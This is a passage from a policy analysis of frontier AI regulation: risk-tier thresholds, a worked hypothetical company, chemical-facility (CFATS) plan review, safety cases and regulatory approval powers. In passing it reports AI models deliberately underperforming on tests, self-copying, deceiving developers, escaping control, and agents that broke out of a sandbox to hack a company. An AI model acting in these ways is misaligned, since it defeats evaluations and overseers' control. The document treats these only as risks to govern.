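A threshold based on annual AI research spending avoids that gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory language that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law can cover a new company without waiting a year. A company could still fall outside the law by booking research costs under another heading, or by finding a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

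A third version uses the company's market value. Under a legislative framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and one worth less would get its charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". Valuation seems the least suitable of the three financial measures, because it can double in a funding round without any change to the company's models.

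### Whether to cover companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer spending to compute as a threshold partly because they think the law should apply to companies, whereas a compute threshold determines which models are large enough to regulate. They would identify the few companies working at the frontier and regulate each company's activities as a whole.

One argument for assigning tiers to developers rather than models is that some risks aren't tied to any one model. A company might fail to guard a new training method, and a foreign government could steal it and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is below the compute threshold. Two models might also be dangerous in combination, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent with no hazardous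 biological knowledge and the other is a weaker model that has some.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier. A bank's failure to manage its affairs can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking because deployed systems need continual monitoring and constantly face new attacks. Companies also change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would need to revise a company-based test less often.

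I find this persuasive about who should be covered, but it does less to settle who belongs in which tier.

 

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. A spending test would put all of them in the same class, even though some of their models are much more dangerous than others. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow requirements that depend on a model's properties, as long as those properties don't determine whether the law applies. A regulator could therefore use spending to decide which developers must file a safety plan and use model capability to decide how closely to review each plan.

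### Measured capability

Capability tests come closest to measuring the hazard itself. A biology test might compare how well people with a model's help and people with only internet search carry out steps towards making a dangerous organism. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of harm. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among the usual parts of their plans. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is based on capability levels.

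OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its two risk levels, High and Critical, in only three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI put some other dangers, including models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform on tests, in a research category because they did not yet meet all these conditions. A model could therefore become more dangerous in one of those ways without reaching a higher level. The categories may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

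A developer can also be placed in too low a tier because its tests were weak. Caputo and colleagues treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since testers may not discover everything it can do, and other software can extend its abilities after release. They also warn that a model may do badly on most tasks but very well on a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a bad result brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. That problem is smaller if the company is already regulated and has to run the tests anyway.

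Testing every model thoroughly would be expensive, so a regulator might begin with a cheaper screen. A sample policy from METR lets a developer use low-cost tests while its models are well behind the frontier of a stated date, such as early 2024. If a model scores too high on general ability or on hazardous skills, more thorough tests and safeguards apply. Fixing the date matters because, under a definition based on the current frontier, a dangerous model could drop out of coverage when someone built a better one. Australia's government, which announced plans for a frontier AI law in November 2026, could face this problem if it keeps to its description of the target as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet set thresholds.

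The White House framework also seems aimed at the leading models. It would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software, according to Politico's sources, cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A cheap model can still be good at one dangerous task, as o1-mini was at coding.

### How the model is deployed

How a model is deployed determines who can use it, what systems it can access, and whether the developer can still intervene. Officials could record whether the model is in research, in use by employees or available to the public, whether it has internet access, and whether the company has published the weights. Most of these facts are easier to establish than a model's capabilities, at least for a public release.

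Two models with identical test results could belong in different tiers if outsiders can obtain the weights of only one. A company that keeps the weights can filter requests and monitor users, but it loses those controls once other people run the model themselves. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one.

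OpenAI's internal reviews already consider both a model's capability and its deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees, and release to outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. At each stage, the company considers whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave.

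A model can be high-risk even if the public can't use it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. A company might also use an unreleased model to design its successor. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that the panel of experts that advised California in November recommended making developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure would help a regulator assign internal use to a risk tier, since sales and user numbers don't measure it.

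Some lawmakers have tried to regulate by the purpose for which a customer uses a model, which is different from deployment. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans for AI systems that affect access to jobs, credit and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed a risk plan merely to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Tiering by purpose also suits frontier risks badly, because a customer can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

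### Proposals for a common scale

Because developers define their own risk levels, a regulator can't assume that two companies' "high" models are equally dangerous. Caputo and colleagues propose a common approach based on expected harm, which combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In their illustration, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. They would use numerical estimates wherever possible. For risks that nobody can estimate usefully, they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full disaster at the top and partial versions lower down. They would use capability alone only where scenarios don't work either.

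They think cybersecurity is the best area in which to start estimating risk numerically, because it has established methods and organisations already report attacks. They also expected AI to cause minor cyber harms before major ones, which would give analysts incidents to count. The breaches of 2026 have supplied some of that evidence, but smaller intrusions are still a poor guide to the chance of an attack that kills 50 people. For loss of control over an AI system, the group doubts that anyone can yet estimate severity.

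Because the estimates are uncertain, Caputo and colleagues want a safety buffer that moves borderline cases into a higher tier. The buffer would be larger where measurement is worse and where the tier is higher. They also allow safeguards to move a system into a lower tier, which raises the same difficulty as the chemical sites' fences. A regulator could avoid this difficulty by recording a rating before safeguards and another after, and using the first to decide how closely to check the plan.

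*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American policy paper, proposes that the government define the risk tiers. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. They would be based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories.

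Companies could then no longer choose the thresholds that determine how much protection they need. But the paper leaves the hard part, setting the boundaries between levels, to the agencies, and gives them six months to publish those boundaries. A nuclear site can measure its radioactive material, and a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling, but an AI agency would need agreed tests before it could place a model on the scale. It could probably publish a provisional scale in six months, though the chemical programme's experience suggests the first version would need correcting.

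### One developer placed by each measure

Larkspur, a hypothetical American company, sells access to one large model in the United States and Europe. Training the model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Last year the company earned $180 million and spent $1.4 billion on frontier AI research, and investors value it at $12 billion. Tests suggest the model would reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity but not for biology. The model now runs only on Larkspur's servers, but the company plans to publish the weights in six months.

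| Measure | Line | Larkspur | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute, EU | 10²⁵ operations | 6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk, with safety duties |
| Compute, California | 10²⁶ operations | 6 × 10²⁵ | Not a frontier developer |
| Revenue, California | $500 million | $180 million | Below the line for a safety plan |
| Research spending, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | Covered |
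| Valuation, Jayapal's framework | $1 billion | $12 billion | Congress must approve its charter |
| Capability, OpenAI's levels | High | High in cybersecurity only | Safeguards needed before release |
| Deployment | No agreed line | Closed now, open in six months | Higher risk once the weights are public |

The same model puts Larkspur in the upper class in Europe, but California's law doesn't cover the company. Suppose Larkspur uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning. This raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and makes Larkspur a frontier developer in California. It must then report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it still doesn't have to write a safety plan. If its revenue then rises to $600 million, it will need a plan the following year, even if the model hasn't changed. Publishing the weights wouldn't change the result of any compute or financial test, but Larkspur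 would lose its ability to block dangerous requests.

An expected-harm scale would produce another result. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack using the model at 2 percent, for an expected loss of $20 million. If the upper tier starts at $50 million, Larkspur falls below it. But if the analysts think the true chance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 10 percent, the expected loss ranges from $2 million to $100 million. A safety buffer wide enough to cover that uncertainty would put Larkspur in the upper tier.

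These results also depend on how a law combines its measures. California requires a plan only from developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds. A law that required one from any developer that exceeds at least one of several thresholds would cover Larkspur, whose plan officials would otherwise not have, along with some companies that pose little danger. Because there are so few frontier developers, reading a handful of unnecessary plans would add little work for the regulator, which could also ask for a shorter filing from companies that exceed only one threshold.

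## Full review of a safety plan

The American chemical programme, CFATS, has the most useful record of how officials review a plan once a company's tier requires one, because they put thousands of security plans through the same steps and Congress's researchers kept count. AI regulators have no equivalent procedure yet. People in Washington still disagree about whether a review should end in a binding decision, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made different proposals.

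### How the chemical programme reviewed a plan

Shea (2014), in *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes the sequence for a standard plan.

1. Submission. After receiving its final tier, a site wrote a plan that addressed the weaknesses in its vulnerability assessment and the kinds of attack the Department of Homeland Security had identified. The plan also had to explain how the site met whichever of the 18 performance standards applied to it. Higher tiers had to meet stricter versions of the standards.
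2. Desk review. Officials compared the plan with the standards. They usually had to discuss it with the site, and often asked for more information and a revised plan.
3. Letter of authorization. If the plan looked satisfactory on paper, the department issued this letter and scheduled an inspection.
4. On-site inspection. Inspectors compared the plan with the conditions they found at the site.
5. Letter of approval. The site generally had 45 days after the inspection to amend its plan. Officials reviewed the result and, if it met the standards, approved it. The site then had to carry it out.
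6. Compliance inspections. About a year later, inspectors returned to check whether the site had done what it promised. Later visits depended on its tier.

The desk review determined whether the plan would be good enough if all its claims were true, and the inspection checked those claims.

If a plan still fell short after the inspection, the department could issue a notice of deficiency and require a new plan. It had to identify in writing what needed improvement. If the new plan also fell short, the department could disapprove it, and the site could contest the decision. Under the law, a site that stayed out of compliance could face an order to comply by a fixed date, then a fine, and eventually an order to cease operation.

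Officials could not reject a plan because it lacked a particular measure. They could tell a site's operator that the perimeter was not secure, but they could not require a fence of a certain height. This probably made reviews slower, since an operator who knew only that the perimeter was too weak had to propose another measure and wait for another decision.

Under CFATS, sites didn't need approval to open and kept operating while they waited for it, so a slow review mostly left the public exposed to sites that nobody had checked. A British offshore operator can't begin work until the regulator accepts its plan, so delays cost it money.

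### The backlog

The department repeatedly missed its own deadlines for inspections. In 2007 it told Congress that inspections would begin by the end of that year, but the first authorization inspection took place in July 2010. It promised to inspect every tier 1 site by the end of 2010, then moved the date to the end of 2011, but it suspended inspections to revise the process and did not resume them until July 2012. By August 2012 it had authorized only about 60 plans.

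It then sped up, but not enough. Shea's figures for late 2013 allow a simple projection for the 3,406 sites that had final tiers.

| Step | Done | Remaining | Monthly pace | Time to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorization | 883 | 2,523 | 61 | 41 months |
| Approval | 362 | 3,044 | 28 | 109 months |

At that pace, the department would have approved the last plan around the end of 2022, fifteen years after the programme began. The projection also leaves out 884 sites that were still waiting for a final tier and didn't have to submit a plan until they got one. With those sites included, authorization would have taken 56 months and approval 140.

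Approvals lagged partly because of the inspections. Inspectors had made 554 authorization inspections by November 2013, about 190 more than the number of approved plans. Some sites were probably still using their 45 days, and others needed another visit. The earlier step of assigning tiers was also slow. The department's inspector general found that sites in tiers 1 and 2 waited an average of 4.8 months for their assignment, and as long as a year.

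Reviews were much further along by February 2015. The updated edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* reported 2,646 authorized plans and 1,526 approved ones. Over the previous year, the department had authorized an average of 132 plans a month and approved 85. The number of regulated sites had fallen from 4,290 to about 3,600. The report estimated that the remaining inspections and approvals for authorized plans would take about two more years.

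At 85 approvals a month, a list of 3,600 sites would have taken the department until early 2017, but it declared the backlog cleared in 2016. A shorter list may explain the difference. By September 2016 there were only 2,947 high-risk sites. If the 1,526 sites with approved plans all stayed on the list, about 1,420 others needed approval, which would have taken 17 months and ended in July 2016. This estimate is rough because sites were joining and leaving the list throughout. The faster pace of approvals mattered more than the shorter list, since at 28 approvals a month even 1,420 plans would have taken more than four years.

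The department had introduced an integrated review process in August 2012, and its staff had become more experienced. They had also started with the top tiers, and plans from lower-tier sites may have been simpler. Some of the backlog disappeared without anyone reviewing a plan, because sites closed or gave up enough of their chemicals to leave the programme.

These figures don't measure whether the approved plans worked. By December 2014 inspectors had made only 61 compliance inspections, so they had not yet returned to most approved sites to check whether the promised measures were in place. The same inspectors also handled approvals, so each return visit left less time for plans still awaiting approval.

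### A similar sequence for AI security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, including CFATS, and uses them to design several for AI. The mandatory regime, SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress and a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce. It would cover developers of general-purpose models above risk thresholds based on training compute.

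A developer would register its model and submit a self-assessment. The institute would assign a risk tier, and the developer would submit a security plan. Officials would review the plan, decide whether to approve it, and inspect the company. After approval, the developer would undergo continuing audits, report incidents, and file a risk report every quarter. If the developer failed to meet the requirements, the institute could require a corrective plan, impose rising penalties, publish the failure, or suspend the developer's operations.

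This is close to the chemical sequence, except that government testers would also try to break into the developer's systems. A chemical inspector can judge a fence reasonably well by looking at it, but reading a list of computer security controls may give an inspector little idea whether a skilled attacker could get past them.

SAFE-AI could also repeat a weakness of the chemical programme. Developers would assess themselves before tiers are assigned, but the Department of Homeland Security did not trust chemical sites' self-assessments enough to use them for tiering. The AI institute would need some way to check developers' answers at the start, or it would have to base tiers mainly on compute.

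SAFE-AI is narrower in scope than a safety plan. Its purpose is to prevent the theft, misuse or compromise of models. Approving a security plan would not establish whether a company had set its capability thresholds correctly, or what it should do about a model that deceives its developers.

Mitch and colleagues rate this design highest for security and likely compliance, and worst for burden on industry. They also outline a voluntary authorization for companies that sell to the federal government, and an industry certification scheme. Both would be easier on developers but cover fewer of them or require less. These ratings are judgments drawn from case studies, and nobody has tested the designs. The case studies suggest that a regulator with severe penalties seldom has to use them. In most of the seven regimes, officials seemed to reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful failures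 and otherwise had companies fix the problem.

### What an examiner would look for in an AI plan

A chemical reviewer started with 18 standards that the government had written. An AI reviewer would start with a plan whose standards the company mostly wrote for itself, and would have to examine those as well. Going through the usual parts of a plan in order, a reviewer might ask:

- Does the plan cover every model that matters, including models that only employees use?
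- Has the company left out a severe risk, and if so, does it give a good reason?
- Would it be acceptable to release a model that falls just below a threshold with no extra safeguards? If not, the threshold is too high.
- Did the testers try hard to draw out the model's full ability, and did they test it with the tools that real users will have?
- Has anyone with enough skill and time tried to defeat the safeguards?
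- Who can halt a release, what result obliges them to do it, and what happens if that person disagrees?

Existing American state laws don't let officials demand a better answer to the third question.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) describes the access an outside evaluator would need to answer questions like these. The evaluator would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, use its most capable models, and question the developer. It would then publish a review of whether the report contained enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether the redactions were justified. The review would also say where the evaluator disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. A government examiner could work from the same list.

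Anthropic also proposes a sensible test for the public version of a risk report. A reader should be able to reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone who has all the company's information. A report fails this test if the risk looks acceptable only with the redacted material, or if that material would make the risk look worse.

Examiners need to check redactions because an ordinary compliance audit doesn't test whether the published report is complete. Khan (2026) notes this limitation in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal of the same name. She recommends that companies file a confidential full copy with a regulator, and that somebody have authority to settle disputes over what they may withhold.

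The chemical programme's division between desk review and inspection carries over fairly well to AI safety plans. In a desk review, an examiner can decide whether the thresholds, tests and safeguards would be adequate if they worked as described. To find out whether they do, the examiner has to rerun some of the tests, read the original results, and try to get past the safeguards.

### Safety cases as review documents

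A safety plan describes what a company will do with its models in general. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator could review the plan once and then ask for a safety case whenever the company wanted to do something important with a new model.

British offshore operators already submit safety cases. Britain introduced the requirement after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

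A safety case begins with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reader can check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. An AI developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even though it could cause one. For very advanced systems, the developer might also rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible. The last two arguments depend on methods for establishing a model's trustworthiness, which are much less mature than ordinary capability tests.

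The example of Larkspur, the hypothetical company from the discussion of tiers, shows how the structure helps a reviewer. Larkspur's model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity but not for biology, and the company wants to publish the weights in six months. Its main claim would be that publishing them will not materially raise the chance of a catastrophe.

For biology, Larkspur can argue inability. Suppose it ran a trial in which novices with the model did no better at laboratory tasks than novices with internet search. An examiner would first ask whether the testers fine-tuned the model on biological data, because anyone who downloads the weights will be able to. The size of the trial matters too. With 20 people in each group, it would usually fail to detect an increase in the success rate from 10 percent to 25 percent, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence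 of safety.

For cybersecurity, Larkspur can't use the inability argument, because its own tests put the model at High. It can argue that its filters and monitoring prevent serious misuse, and that may be true while the model runs on its servers. But publishing the weights removes those controls, so the argument wouldn't cover an open release. A reader might miss this in a long descriptive plan, because the sections on safeguards and open release could each look reasonable. In a safety case, the company has to connect them. Larkspur would have to keep the weights private, weaken the model's hacking skills in a way that outsiders can't easily reverse, or find another argument.

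The main danger is that a company decides its model is safe and then collects evidence to support that conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the design flaws that led to the fire. A reviewer who only checks that each claim has a document attached would make the same mistake. As a precaution, the regulator can have some of its staff write the strongest case against release and require the company to answer it.

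### Few plans, but harder ones

The chemical programme had thousands of sites, but Khan counts only roughly five frontier AI developers, and METR found published plans from twelve companies. At the programme's slowest measured pace of 28 approvals a month, officials would approve twelve plans in under two weeks.

AI plans would take far longer to review than that. Many chemical sites store the same substances in similar ways, so understanding one warehouse helps an inspector assess the next, but each AI developer uses its own thresholds and tests. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves, so a reviewer can't check claims about either against a standard. A chemical site's layout also tends to stay the same, while a new AI model can make last year's safety argument obsolete.

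By a rough calculation, a regulator would need 42 specialists. Suppose each of five developers produces four important models a year, and the regulator reviews every model twice, before employees begin using it widely and before public release. That makes 40 reviews a year. A team of six specialists that needs two months for each review can do six a year, so the regulator needs seven teams. Even at $500,000 per person, they would cost $21 million a year. Khan reads a recent draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for the federal government's AI testing centre, so salaries need not be the obstacle.

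Finding the 42 people would be harder. Khan thinks a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Flexible hiring rules would help a government recruit them quickly but, as she points out, wouldn't close the gap in pay. The agency would also need rules on conflicts of interest, since some examiners would be judging former employers and perhaps future ones.

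The small number of developers weakens one common argument for outsourcing reviews. Governments use private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. Khan argues that with about five developers, officials could do the reviews themselves, and that this might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new private industry. She acknowledges that the number of reviews could grow as developers produce more versions and use more models internally.

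Time may be a bigger problem than volume. Chemical sites in the top tiers waited nearly five months on average just to be assigned a tier. An AI developer could release a new model in that time, leaving examiners to finish reviewing one that most customers had stopped using.

### Whether the regulator should be able to refuse

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a mandatory review of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre in the Department of Commerce, would examine each model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model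 without penalty. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff.

OpenAI argues that developers learn from releasing models in stages, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Dean Ball also supported this part of the blueprint, saying in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. He worried that the classified testing in President Trump's June order could become a permit system in practice.

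Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but she describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". If CAISI warned that a model could help cause a catastrophe and the company released it anyway, the company would face bad publicity and possibly a lawsuit afterwards, neither of which would undo the catastrophe.

She objects even more strongly to the deadline, because plans would be most likely to pass without review when CAISI was busiest. If plans in the chemical programme had passed automatically after, say, a year, most of them would have passed unread in the programme's first five years. OpenAI reasonably answers that without a deadline, a company could wait indefinitely for an agency that Congress had failed to fund. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which would give the agency a chance to finish while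 still guaranteeing the company an answer.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government more power, but only in narrow circumstances. To suspend a model's development, release or internal use, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage (see the survey of current rules). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that no other federal department, agency or officer could do so.

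Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model that might kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. This describes the blocking power fairly, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. The bill's other duties would still apply, and a court order that takes a product off the market is a drastic remedy that lawmakers might well reserve for disasters.

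The burden of proof is a bigger problem. The government would have to show that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, using evidence that comes largely from the company and its evaluators. Analysts can't yet reliably estimate most of these risks, so a judge who wanted firm evidence might refuse to act against a model that most experts thought dangerous.

Anthropic's own framework from June contains a better option. It would let an agency act in any of four situations:

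- The company has not completed and published the required reports or outside evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk. A court could settle most disputes about the first three situations without deciding how dangerous the model is. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represents the framework's proposals. But press accounts of the bill mention only imminent danger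 as a ground for blocking. They also list three kinds of danger and omit the framework's fourth, automated AI research that could speed up the others.

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, may go further than Anthropic's draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it would require developers to write plans for severe risks and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that it would also let the government halt dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

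The government has already blocked models without using any of these procedures. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of restrictions under export-control law. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict a model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) says a coherent strategy behind the administration's actions is hard to find. Rejecting a formal power to block models would not necessarily leave release decisions to companies, because officials might keep using laws written for other purposes, with no published test that developers could prepare for. Anthropic's proposed ban on action by other agencies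 would address this, but it would also stop those agencies from acting quickly if the Department of Commerce failed to.

### How well drug-style approval fits

A full approval regime would go further than any of these proposals, because a company could not release a model until the regulator approved it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the obvious precedent, the American system for approving medicines, and concludes that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) argues for a modified version that covers only the largest AI projects. It would require approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards.

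One difficulty with approval is defining the product. A drug company sells the compound it tested, while an AI developer can change a model after release or connect it to new tools. An approval regime would need a rule about which changes require another review. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for clear thresholds for when a later version requires re-evaluation, so this difficulty doesn't favour recommendations over approval.

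Uncertainty about the harm is a more serious objection. A drug trial measures defined outcomes in a defined group of patients, but nobody can run an equivalent trial for a rare catastrophe. Poor evidence makes both approval decisions and recommendations less reliable, but a mistaken refusal does more damage than a mistaken recommendation. A regulator could reduce that damage by first approving a closely monitored release to a small group of customers, then widening it as evidence came in. This works only for harms that show some warning signs on a small scale.

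AI risks can also spread far beyond the customer, and they can begin before there is a product to sell. A thief could steal a model during development, or the model could escape its developer's control. Approval just before release would come too late to prevent either. Salvador's earlier approval stage, before large-scale training, is meant to address this problem. There would be no finished model to test at that point, so the regulator would in effect review the safety plan, judging the company's security, planned tests and conditions for stopping.

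Carpenter and Ezell's remaining concern is that responsibility is divided among the company that trains a model, another that adapts it, and a third that builds it into a product. A regulator could attach conditions to an approval, such as limits on who may fine-tune the model, but these would be very hard to enforce after the developer published the weights. The regulator would therefore have to treat publishing the weights as a separate decision that is hard to reverse.

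Approval could also make the public too confident. Khan warns that if companies largely write an agency's tests, its endorsement gives their preferences the authority of a government judgment. She suggests that the agency publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content. Salvador lists further problems with his own proposal, including how to specify when a model is ready for deployment and how to test it reliably. Until someone solves these problems, a regulator with full approval powers would often have to guess whether a model is ready.

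A regulator also needs protection from political pressure. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of similar ability to the same standards, and would give developers a fast appeal to the courts. These safeguards would also suit an approval regime, although each appeal would add to the delay.

The evidence supports a limited power to refuse releases more strongly than it supports full approval. Even an inexperienced agency can tell whether a company has submitted its safety case, let a qualified evaluator test the model, and answered the evaluator's questions. Congress could now let the agency delay a release if the company hasn't done these things. Refusing a release because the agency disagrees with the company about the risk would require examiners the government hasn't yet hired and better tests.

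## Template plans and expedited approval

The chemical programme's template route opened in June 2015 as the Expedited Approval Program. It let sites in tiers 3 and 4 follow a ready-made list of measures instead of designing their own plans. Congress meant it mainly for smaller companies that lacked the staff to write a standard plan, but almost nobody used it.

### How expedited approval worked

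The Department of Homeland Security published guidance with 157 security measures, covering detection, delaying intruders, emergency response, cybersecurity and security management. According to GAO, many were far more specific than the programme's 18 performance standards. A site that relied on a fence had to build it from listed materials and to a stated height. It also had to practise its response plans at least every two years and begin extra precautions within eight hours of a warning of a raised threat.

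The U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* set most of the procedure.

1. Notice. The site told the department at least 30 days ahead that it would file this way.
2. Filing. A newly tiered site had 120 days to send in its plan, with a tick beside each measure it had in place. It could also list measures that it would complete within 12 months.
3. Certification. The owner or operator signed a statement, under penalty of perjury, that they had visited the site, checked it against the plan, and committed the resources to carry the plan out.
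4. Paper check. Officials looked for missing ticks, weak explanations and a missing signature. They had 100 days to notify the site of any deficiency in writing.
5. Acceptance. If the plan passed, the department accepted it without inspecting the site.
6. Compliance inspection. About a year later, inspectors would visit to see whether the site had done what it certified.

A site could depart from the list if it explained each "material deviation" separately. Chemical Facility Security News, a specialist blog, gives the example of intrusion detection. The guidance named several kinds of detector, and a site could choose any of them without explaining its choice. A site that used something else had to show that the substitute met the performance standard. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a 2019 fact sheet from the agency that later ran the programme, adds that the substitute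 had to provide comparable security. Officials therefore had to use judgment only where a site departed from the list.

The department could reject a plan only if it was "facially deficient", meaning that the available information did not support the owner's certification that the site's security was adequate. In practice, a plan failed if it lacked measures that satisfied the standards, explained a deviation poorly, or misdescribed or omitted something. Officials could also use information from outside the plan. For example, they could reject a plan if the owner ticked the box saying that the site held no chemicals regulated for the danger of their release, but the site's earlier survey listed some.

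GAO explains that if officials found a site's expedited plan deficient, the site could not correct the error and file again. It had to write a standard plan or adopt an industry-wide one. The statute did allow a second certified plan if inspectors later found the security inadequate because the site had misrepresented, omitted or poorly described something. If the department then suspended the certification, it had to recommend specific fixes, and the site had 90 days to submit a revised plan. Oddly, a site could therefore lose its eligibility over a drafting error that officials noticed on paper, but get another chance if a misleading description went unnoticed until the inspection.

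### Why the listed measures were strict

A template has to work without the conversation and site visit that normally accompany a standard plan, which pushed the department towards stricter measures. Under the standard process, for example, a site could propose to search a random share of incoming vehicles, and inspectors could judge whether this was good enough. Officials told GAO that they could not evaluate random searches from a form, so the template required sites to search every vehicle.

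Searching every vehicle could easily cost more than the template saved. Suppose 20 vehicles arrive each working day and each search takes five minutes of a guard's time at $25 an hour. Over 250 working days, searching them all would cost about $10,400, compared with about $1,040 for a random tenth. One of the two sites that used the template probably saved $2,500 to $3,500 in consultants' fees, according to the contractor who prepared its plan. A site with this much traffic would lose that saving within about five months. It could propose random searches as a deviation, but if officials weren't persuaded, it would have used up its only attempt.

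DHS's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Expedited Approval Program* states that officials would not apply the strict measures it lists to standard plans from other sites.

Skipping the first inspection was less risky for sites already in the programme. Chemical Facility Security News noted in 2015 that inspectors had visited almost all of them at least once. A newly regulated site, however, could operate for about a year based only on a signed form.

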